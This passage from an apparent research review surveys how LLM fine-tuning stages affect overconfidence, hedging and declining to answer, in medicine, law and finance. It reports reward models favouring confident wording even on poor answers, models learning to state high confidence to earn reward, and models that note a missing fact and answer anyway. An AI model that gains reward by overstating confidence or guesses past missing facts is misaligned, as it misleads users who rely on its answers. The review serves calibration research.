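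The essay also points out that good examples of doubt are hard to write. Suppose a doctor writes example answers to 100 questions about drug doses, and the model learned 70 of those doses in pretraining. For these 70, the doctor's unhedged answers train the model to state what it has learned. For the other 30, they train it to state a precise dose without basis. To write "I don't know" in the right places, the doctor would have to find out which 30 doses the model had not learned, which is harder than looking up the doses.

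This account doesn't depend on raters or rewards, so supervised fine-tuning alone could produce the effect. Pretraining would also contribute, because the model learns there to build on earlier claims. The essay doesn't test the idea, but it fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat-tuned models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn. A reader's comment under the essay gives a counterexample in which the reasoning model o1 started to state a fact it had not yet worked out, stopped, and then derived it, so at least some post-trained models can break the habit.

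### Hedges and boosters before and after RLHF

The best evidence that preference fine-tuning raises confidence concerns wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine chat-tuned models on 284 MMLU questions with 49 prompts. With the plain prompt, at most 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty (a booster) or doubt (a hedge). When the other 48 prompts asked for a level of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Answers with boosters were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges.

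The researchers then compared three OpenAI models from different stages: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The first two used more hedges than boosters, and the third did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but the researchers had only its base and fully tuned versions, so they couldn't separate the effects of supervised and preference fine-tuning. The evidence that RLHF raises confidence therefore comes from one family of models, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method from one model to the next. The prompts also asked for expressions of certainty, so the test measures which kind a model uses when prompted, not how often it hedges unprompted.

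A reward model that penalises hedges would explain the reversal. The researchers used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score short responses, such as "I think it's", to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge implies that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

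The comparisons used to train this reward model show a much weaker bias. In four public datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters had no general liking for strong claims. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If that means they lost by 54.5% to 45.5%, a reward model that learned only this preference would separate the two by

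$$\ln\frac{54.5}{45.5}\approx 0.18$$

A difference of 5.89 must have another source. The reward model may have learned to penalise something that often accompanies hedging, such as evasive or wrong answers. Its scores may also be unreliable for unfinished responses like "I think it's", because it was trained on full texts. The counts also don't prove that raters disliked hedging itself, because the researchers did not compare hedged and plain texts of equal accuracy.

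### How readers treat plain statements

Because plain statements scored highest, preference fine-tuning could make a model sound surer by removing hedges like "I think", without adding boosters like "I'm certain". Removing a hedge has almost the same effect on readers as replacing it with a booster. In the same study, 25 people saw questions about little-known capitals, each with the opening words of an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time after a booster, nearly as often after a plain statement, and only about 10% of the time after a hedge.

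Early overconfidence also had a lasting effect. Three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. The first group, for whom Marvin's hedges and boosters matched its accuracy, chose correctly in 97% of rounds. In the first 20 rounds, the second group saw five wrong answers with boosters and chose correctly 76% of the time. It chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, although Marvin's wording was reliable by then. The third group saw five right answers with hedges and later recovered to 98%.

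All the participants were in the United States and answered trivia questions. Someone asking about a lease or a lump in the neck has more reason to check the answer, but may also find it harder to check.

### How a reward sharpens probabilities

Preference fine-tuning can affect token probabilities by a separate route. In DPO, the trained model implies a reward for each answer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

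Solving for the new probability gives the sharpening formula from the three-drug example, which multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model assigns 60% to a notice period of 30 days and 40% to one of 14 days. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, which under Bradley–Terry means that raters would choose the first 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the first answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39:

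$$\frac{0.6\times 7.39}{0.6\times 7.39+0.4}\approx 0.92$$

The 60/40 split becomes 92/8. If the original 60% was calibrated, the model is now 32 points overconfident. The facts in the training text and the model's most likely answer have not changed. If raters had preferred the second answer by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 40% to 83%.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the possible answers to a question only if their rewards differ. But a small difference can have a large effect when β is low. If a model hedges 30% of its answers, the reward difference of 0.18 derived from the raters' choices lowers that share to 23% when β = 0.5 and to about 7% when β = 0.1. A slight bias among raters could therefore remove most hedges, though real training may stop well before it reaches the values the formula gives.

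In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model puts nearly all its probability on one response. They found that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a model settles on one option whether or not it is correct. They also found that a further round of fine-tuning, designed to restore calibration, cut the ECE of most preference-tuned models from at least 14% to less than 7% without reducing performance. Like the success of temperature scaling, this suggests that much of the damage is reversible.

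### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Reward models can also favour high stated confidence directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers and attached confidence scores to them at random: 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. They tested several reward models, including a DPO-trained model, which can serve as one through its implied reward. The table shows how often each gave the higher reward to the answer described:

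| Answer with the higher reward | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer, no scores attached | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| The high-confidence copy of a better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| The high-confidence copy of a worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| The worse answer, if it had high confidence and the better one had low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The third row is the most worrying because the answer was poor and the text was identical apart from the score. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model, so the strength of the bias depends on the reward model.

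Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they trained the reward model further so that high confidence raised the reward of a better answer and lowered that of a worse one. The Llama 3 reward model then favoured high confidence on worse answers only 38% of the time, and it was still about as good at picking the better answer. The second correction changes the reward during training. The software removes the confidence score from the response, calculates the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$:

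$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and an answer earns 0.4, stating 90% confidence lowers the reward to −0.08, and stating 10% raises it to 0.88.

The researchers tested these methods on MMLU's professional subjects, which include medicine and law. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 51%, so the sum of accuracy and ECE gives a fair idea of average stated confidence, provided that nearly all of the error is overconfidence. These are the results when the models answered without reasoning first:

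| Training | Llama 3 8B, ECE | Llama 3 8B, accuracy plus ECE | Mistral 7B, ECE | Mistral 7B, accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.431 | 91% | 0.413 | 92% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.408 | 91% | 0.430 | 93% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.495 | 100% | 0.457 | 94% |
| The same prompts, corrected reward model | 0.385 | 89% | 0.372 | 87% |
| The same prompts, adjusted reward | 0.332 | 81% | 0.369 | 87% |

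Most of the overconfidence was there before RLHF. Ordinary RLHF raised implied confidence by about a point at most. Across all six of the study's question sets, both models and two prompt styles, it lowered ECE in 13 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 11. Leng and colleagues' summary, that ordinary RLHF degraded calibration, is stronger than these results support. However, when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, training with the same biased reward model raised Llama 3's confidence to almost 100%. The reward model's bias can therefore substantially increase overconfidence, but mainly when training lets the model earn reward by stating high confidence.

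The corrections lowered the models' stated confidence, but it still gave almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On these professional questions, AUROC stayed between 49% and 53% for every method in the table, where 50% is chance. Neither correction uses the correct answers, so a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly would still get more reward if the model stated high confidence.

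### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In recent experiments, reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly preserved overconfidence the models already had, although it also rewards lucky guesses and so might be expected to raise confidence a lot.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same data from seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. They measured confidence as the token probability of the model's chosen label or, for open questions, of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On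 the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured stated confidence after training Qwen3 8B on mathematics.

| Test | ECE at start | ECE after supervised fine-tuning | ECE after reinforcement learning | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 78.2% | 80.6% |
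| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, common sense | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 | 67.5% | 73.7% |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, common sense | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 80.5% | 83.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.315 | 59.3% | 64.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, general questions | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.515 | 45.4% | 43.9% |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE wherever it raised accuracy. On the general questions, which were unlike the training data, accuracy fell and ECE rose. Confidence hardly changed in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, where most predictions had a probability close to 1 before and after training. Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both methods, to 0.117 for DPO. The only clear decline was in DPO's AUROC, which fell from 80.6% to 78.5%.

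The supervised results look like the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found, but Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions, whereas the newer studies trained on questions of the same kind as the test. Xie and colleagues also included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were correct. Wang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure in each training response with a target based on how often the model solved the question and whether that response was right. This kind of supervised fine-tuning is close to direct training in calibration, and ordinary assistant training usually contains little of it.

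Another problem with Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison is that their supervised models answered immediately, while the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first. Reasoning can by itself push the probability of the final answer token close to 100%. One of their experiments confirms that this token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 100%.

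A different reward can lower confidence. One version that Wang and colleagues tested adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% lowers its reward by 0.24 on average and stating 95% lowers it by about 0.36, so accurate confidence gets the higher reward. With this reward, ECE on mathematics fell to 0.145.

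But the model still stated only a few high values, because reinforcement learning can reward only the values that the model tries. In all three models that Wang and colleagues examined before this training, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. In their analysis, training pushes the model towards a value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that rarely says "40%" is slow to say it more often, even where it would be accurate. When they started from their supervised model, which had learned a wider range of values, ECE fell further, to 0.086.

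Li, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. When they used confidence before reasoning began to predict whether the model would solve a problem, the AUROC was 59% for the original model, 53% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after reinforcement learning. A score below 50% means that confidence tended to be higher on problems the model went on to get wrong.

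After reasoning, the order reversed. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, using either all the solutions or only the 10% with the highest confidence. Keeping only the most confident solutions raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The researchers trained a third copy with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. This copy's confidence was the most informative before reasoning, with an AUROC of 64%, but near the end of reasoning it was higher in wrong solutions than in right ones.

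Li and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether it matches accuracy, so their results cannot show that any of these methods caused overconfidence. They also tested only one model family on mathematics, so it is unclear whether the same pattern would appear when a model reasons about a diagnosis or a contract.

### Matching each finding to its signal

Supervised and preference fine-tuning are both plausible causes of overconfident token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues show that general instruction data can harm calibration before any preference training, and Tan and colleagues found that every post-training stage of Olmo 2 made calibration worse. The sharpening formula and the work of Xiao and colleagues explain how preference fine-tuning could add to this. If sharpening has already pushed most probabilities close to 1, later training has little room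 to raise them, which is probably why Xie and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues saw so little extra harm.

Stated confidence was already around 90% after supervised fine-tuning in Leng and colleagues' models, and even base models output high percentages for wrong options. Preference fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be the original source of high stated confidence, though a biased reward model can increase it.

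The evidence on wording points most directly to preference fine-tuning, because hedges outnumbered boosters until the models went through RLHF. But it comes from three old OpenAI models, and none of the newer comparisons counted hedges.

The newer experiments are also limited because Xie, Yaldiz, Wang, Li and their colleagues all started from models that had already been through post-training, even where the papers call them "base". Their results show how one more round of training changes an assistant that is often already overconfident, not how the same training would change a calibrated base model. To test the latter, researchers would need to start from a true base model, train separate copies with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same medical, legal and financial questions, and then combine the stages in the usual order. After each stage, they would need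 to measure letter probabilities, stated confidence in the chosen answer, and the share of unprompted answers with a hedge, a booster or neither.

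## Comparing how often base and chat-tuned models decline to answer

On average, post-training makes a model more likely to decline an unanswerable question, so post-training can't simply have removed caution that base models had. The main exception is questions that leave out a fact the answer depends on, which is the case closest to professional advice. A well-documented post-training recipe made models less likely to decline these questions.

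### Scoring abstention

To measure abstention, researchers mix questions that have an answer with questions that don't, and count how often the model declines each kind:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all questions declined}}$$

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 answerable tax questions and 100 unanswerable ones. It declines 10 of the answerable questions and 40 of the unanswerable ones. Its recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declines, is 40%. Its precision, the share of declined questions that are unanswerable, is 80%. A chatbot that declined all 200 would be useless, but it would have perfect recall and 50% precision.

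Because models can decline in many ways, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether each answer was an abstention. The judge counted "I don't know", requests for clarification and corrections of false assumptions as abstentions. It also counted answers with enough caveats, so the scores mix abstention with hedging.

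The researchers checked the judge against 150 responses they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with their labels on 88%. It detected 83% of the real abstentions, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other responses as abstentions. At those rates, a model that declined half of the unanswerable questions would be scored as declining about 46%. The judge's prompt also included the label showing whether the model should have declined, which could have biased its verdicts towards the expected result.

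Base models are harder to score because they only continue text. A base model might follow a question about a lease with three more questions, or with another tenant's story. If that story contains "I'm not sure", as GPT-2's did in the resignation example, the judge may count the response as an abstention. All the hand-labelled responses came from chat-tuned models, so the judge's error rate on base models is unknown.

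Solved examples in the prompt would teach a base model the format, but they could also affect how often it declines. If three of six examples end in "I don't know", the model may decline about half the time. Listing "I don't know" as a lettered option and measuring the probability the model assigns to it avoids rambling continuations, but few people ask a chatbot for advice that way.

### AbstentionBench and the Tülu 3 stages

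AbstentionBench has 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, are unclear, or lack necessary context. Among the 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%. Size made almost no difference among the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 66%, 64% and 68% at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

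To separate the training stages, the researchers tested the Llama 3.1 base models and the checkpoints that the Tülu 3 recipe produced from them. These are the averages across all datasets, with accuracy measured on the answerable questions:

| Stage | 8B, recall | 8B, accuracy | 70B, recall | 70B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
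| After preference fine-tuning (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Meta's own chat-tuned version | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

Preference fine-tuning raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 1 or 2 points. Meta's own post-training, which repeated supervised fine-tuning and DPO several times, raised the smaller model's recall by 22 points.

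Supervised and preference fine-tuning raised recall in most scenarios, but recall fell when questions lacked necessary context, dropping sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Twelve of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets test such questions, which probably explains why supervised fine-tuning left the smaller model's average almost unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the Tülu data contains too few of these questions. If nearly every request in the training data includes the necessary facts, a model that imitates the responses learns to answer.

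The gains elsewhere may come partly from training on similar requests. The Tülu data includes training examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and seven of the benchmark's 30 subsets come from CoCoNot's test questions. This overlap makes the benchmark less useful for measuring general caution, but the gains do show that post-training can teach a model to decline.

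How often base models decline to answer depends on what counts as declining. A recall of 44% is not rare, although some of the responses counted could be rambling or caveats. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used a much stricter rule. They told models to write "I don't know" in a marked box if they didn't know the answer, and counted only that exact reply. On unanswerable questions, two Qwen2.5 base models and two chat-tuned models all started with average abstention rates between 0% and 20%. A base model that expressed doubt in other words would have scored zero, so this rule probably understates abstention as much as the judge overstates it.

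Under both rules, base models answered more than half of the questions they should have declined. The failure therefore existed before post-training, which reduced it on average. For questions with missing context, however, the drop during supervised fine-tuning means post-training caused part of the problem.

### When the question leaves out a fact

Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The right dose is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. A useful reply would ask for the weight or explain the multiplication. A chatbot that names one dose has assumed a weight, and the owner can't tell that from the answer.

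The medical part of the benchmark comes from *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned exam questions into simulated consultations. In one, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the model must choose among four drugs. The full record adds that she feels hopeless, has lost weight and drinks wine instead of eating. *MediQ* tested models with the full record, with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and with no patient information.

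The models always answered unless the prompt offered the option of asking a question. When they could ask for more information, they were 11.3% less accurate than when they answered at once from the same limited information. Asking them to assess their confidence before each decision worked better, especially when they explained their reasoning and the researchers combined several assessments. The best version improved accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still 10.3% below what models achieved with the full record.

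AbstentionBench uses the most extreme version, which removes all patient information and leaves only a question such as "What is the best treatment for this patient?" and the answer options. Recall on these questions was close to zero, meaning that models almost always chose a treatment instead of abstaining. The exam format probably explains part of this, as with MetaMedQA.

### Training for reasoning

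Shi and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly, by training their four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. The chat-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training, and declined 8% afterwards. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward:

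| Model | Declined after ordinary training | Declined after training with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat-tuned | 8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, base | 0% | 4% |

The method is the same in both columns, so the loss of abstention comes from what is rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Only the smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to abstain. Accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell by at most 5 points.

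After training only on mathematical problems, the larger Qwen base model also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%. It could have learned real caution or a habit of refusing anything that isn't mathematics. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the test included no answerable questions outside mathematics.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the chat-tuned models they were built on. They report that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention recall fell from 66% to 46% for a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and from 71% to 43% for s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5. The reported 24% is therefore a drop in percentage points, equal to about a third of the original recall.

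The drop was measured in only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions, so the drop is evidence about supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, not reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

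### Identifying the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models often answer even after writing that a fact is missing. In one AbstentionBench problem, a ladder slides down a wall and the model must work out how fast its top is moving, without being given the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly wrote that the length was missing, tried several possible lengths, and then chose one of the four options.

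In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems. When a model's reasoning ran on without reaching an answer, the researchers interrupted it many times, each time asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of these cases, the model answered "I don't know" at least once, but a single "I don't know" among so many interruptions is weak evidence. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, but that question reveals that it is.

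Their stronger evidence comes from the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained on these could separate answerable from unanswerable problems, and by the end of the reasoning it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. A second system that monitored this signal and prompted the model to reconsider raised abstention in the weakest model from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only a percentage point. The activations contained information about answerability that the models did not normally use when finishing an answer, much as Tan and colleagues found with calibration.

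Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, extended the comparison to six model families. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The reverse was true of the ordinary chat-tuned versions. Part of this contrast could come from reasoning models answering more questions correctly. The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Training models with a reward that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

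### Newer models in medicine, law and finance

Newer medical tests find the same failure in commercial models. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and let five models abstain. They also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and had language models judge whether each reply gave guidance too soon. A safety prompt told the models to abstain when uncertain and ask for missing context:

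| Model | MedQA, answered anyway | MedQA, with safety prompt | HealthBench, answered too soon | HealthBench, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

The HealthBench averages include many questions that gave enough information. When physicians thought more context was necessary but nothing suggested an emergency, the models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases. In one case, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors and little else, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. When an incomplete question did suggest an emergency, the models answered too soon in only 5% to 36% of cases. The questions were open-ended, so the multiple-choice exam format can't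 be the only reason that models answer without enough facts.

The available answer options also affect how often models abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit option to abstain helped more than a larger model or more elaborate prompting. But *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rarely chose "I abstain" even when the question was hidden. In *CLEAR* (2026), which tested 17 models, abstention fell when the option changed from rejecting the answers to admitting uncertainty, and fell again when it became a request for help. Given one wrong answer and an option to ask for help, the models asked only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice.

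The latest models do ask for more information when the prompt presents asking as a normal next step. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen asked in 80% of cases. But it also asked in half of the cases when it had all the evidence, so it was not just responding to missing facts. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Such large differences would be surprising if exam text alone determined when models decline, although the models also ran with different reasoning settings.

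AbstentionBench has no legal or financial questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without a lawyer may omit facts because they don't know which ones matter. It cites an experiment in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time, but the prompts were not specific to law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests abstention on case law using CaseHOLD, a dataset in which a model picks which of five holdings a court gave for a cited case. When the right authority is missing, a model that guesses cites the wrong holding. This is the legal equivalent of removing the correct option from an exam question, and it doesn't test whether a model would ask a tenant which country the lease is in.

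Researchers could easily test whether models decline to answer legal and financial questions that leave out a necessary fact. For example, how much more a saver can pay into an Isa this year depends on how much they have already paid in, and whether a dismissed worker can still bring a claim depends on the date of dismissal. Researchers could write several hundred such questions, each with and without the deciding fact, and give them to the Llama 3.1 base models and every Tülu 3 checkpoint. The results would show whether supervised fine-tuning makes models decline less often in these fields too.

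## Using medical, legal and finance models to test the effect of the text

Universities and companies have built many domain-adapted models by training a general language model further for medicine, law or finance. Comparing them with their general counterparts is a natural experiment. If professional text makes models overconfident, the model trained on more of it should be more overconfident, as long as both had the same post-training. The medical results so far don't show this. Calibration mostly improved in the closest test of the effect of added text, and the clearest case of a medical model becoming more overconfident involves fine-tuning.

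### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Suppose researchers copy one base model twice. They continue pretraining the first copy on medical text and the second on the same amount of general text, then put both through identical post-training. The effect of the medical text on overconfidence is

$$(\text{conf}-\text{acc})_{\text{medical text}}-(\text{conf}-\text{acc})_{\text{general text}}$$

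The second copy matters because further training on any text changes a model somewhat.

Models also learn medicine from medical text, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose both copies state 90% confidence in every answer, but the general copy gets 60% of medical questions right and the medical copy gets 68%. The gap between confidence and accuracy would be 30 points for the general copy and 22 for the medical copy, even though the medical text didn't change the model's stated confidence.

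Comparing the probabilities that models assign to answer letters can test whether professional text inflates those probabilities, but not whether it gives written answers their confident tone.

### What developers added to each model

A developer can make a "medical model" by continued pretraining, by fine-tuning, or by both, and the name rarely shows which. The table gives the ancestry of some well-known examples:

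| Model | Starting point | Continued pretraining on the field's text | Fine-tuning afterwards | What a comparison with the starting point tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 base | Yes | No | Text |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 base | Yes | Only in a separate chat version | Text; both for the chat version |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Yes, after chat tuning | No | Text, but in the reverse of the usual order |
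| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| MedGemma-27B | Gemma 3 27B | Unclear | Unclear | Medical training of some kind |
| SaulLM-7B (law) | Mistral 7B base | Yes | Only in the Instruct version | Text; both for the Instruct version |
| BloombergGPT (finance) | None; trained from scratch | About half of its pretraining text | No | Nothing, because it has no general twin |
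| FinMA (finance) | LLaMA | No | Yes | Fine-tuning |

None of these is the ideal experiment. Meditron and Me-LLaMA come close when compared with the Llama 2 base model, but that comparison still lacks the copy trained on extra general text.

### Adding medical papers to a chat model

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, took the chat-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct and continued next-word training on 3 billion tokens of research papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. They did no post-training afterwards, so the only thing they added was text. They then translated ten sets of medical exam questions into seven languages with GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured ECE from the probabilities of the answer letters. The last column is the change in percentage points:

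| Language | Mistral 7B Instruct | BioMistral 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.6% | 13.9% | −2.7 |
| Chinese | 18.1% | 19.7% | +1.6 |
| French | 16.8% | 13.5% | −3.3 |
| German | 18.0% | 15.2% | −2.8 |
| Portuguese | 16.6% | 15.2% | −1.4 |
| Russian | 17.6% | 15.2% | −2.4 |
| Spanish | 16.7% | 14.0% | −2.7 |
| Average | 17.2% | 15.2% | −2.0 |

The error fell in six languages and rose in Chinese. The paper mentions an improvement in English but gives no figure for it. The two models had similar accuracy on the translated questions, so better medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the fall. Each answer was a single letter, so the choice between summed and averaged scores can't have affected this comparison, though it reversed a later one involving BioMistral.

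This is evidence against the idea that medical papers inflate a model's probabilities, but it isn't strong. Labrak and colleagues also merged BioMistral with Mistral Instruct in equal parts, using three methods. If the papers had a steady effect on calibration, each merged model should have an average error of about 16.2%, halfway between its parents. The actual averages were 15.5%, 17.1% and 17.4%. The choice of merging method changed the error about as much as training on 3 billion tokens of medical text did.

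Results on one of the ten question sets, the English version of PubMedQA, were also strange. Accuracy dropped from 72% to 38% after the added training, but compressing BioMistral to 4 bits raised it to about 62%. Compression can't restore lost knowledge, so the added training had probably disrupted how the model chooses among "yes", "no" and "maybe".

The order of training is a bigger problem. Labrak and colleagues added the papers after chat tuning, and the extra next-word training may have undone some of chat tuning's effect on the probabilities, in which case non-medical text might have done the same. The experiment also can't show whether the effect of medical text would survive later post-training, which is what matters for a chatbot.

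Research papers are also not representative of all professional text, so a model trained on patient leaflets or exam guides might behave differently.

Labrak and colleagues tested other medical models too. Meditron-7B had an ECE of 7% to 11%, well below BioMistral's, but this is little evidence about the effect of its text. Meditron got only 38% of the English questions right, and a weak model can have a low ECE by being unsure of everything. Labrak and colleagues also note that the difference may come from the underlying Llama models, which they didn't test.

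### Judging single medical facts

*Fact or Guesswork?* compared how medical and general models judged 3,000 short statements as true or false. The statements were built from a large medical database, with three false statements for every true one. One of the false statements was that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

The medical models Me-LLaMA-13B and Meditron-7B were right 83% and 82% of the time, while the averages for four families of open general models ranged from 59% to 71%. The test penalizes models that tend to say "true", and a model that called every statement false would have scored 75%, more than any of those four averages.

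The medical models were also better calibrated overall. Me-LLaMA's curve ran close to perfect calibration at probabilities above 50%. Meditron's was worse, and the study describes it as overconfident between 40% and 80%. The study reports only curves, not ECE, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

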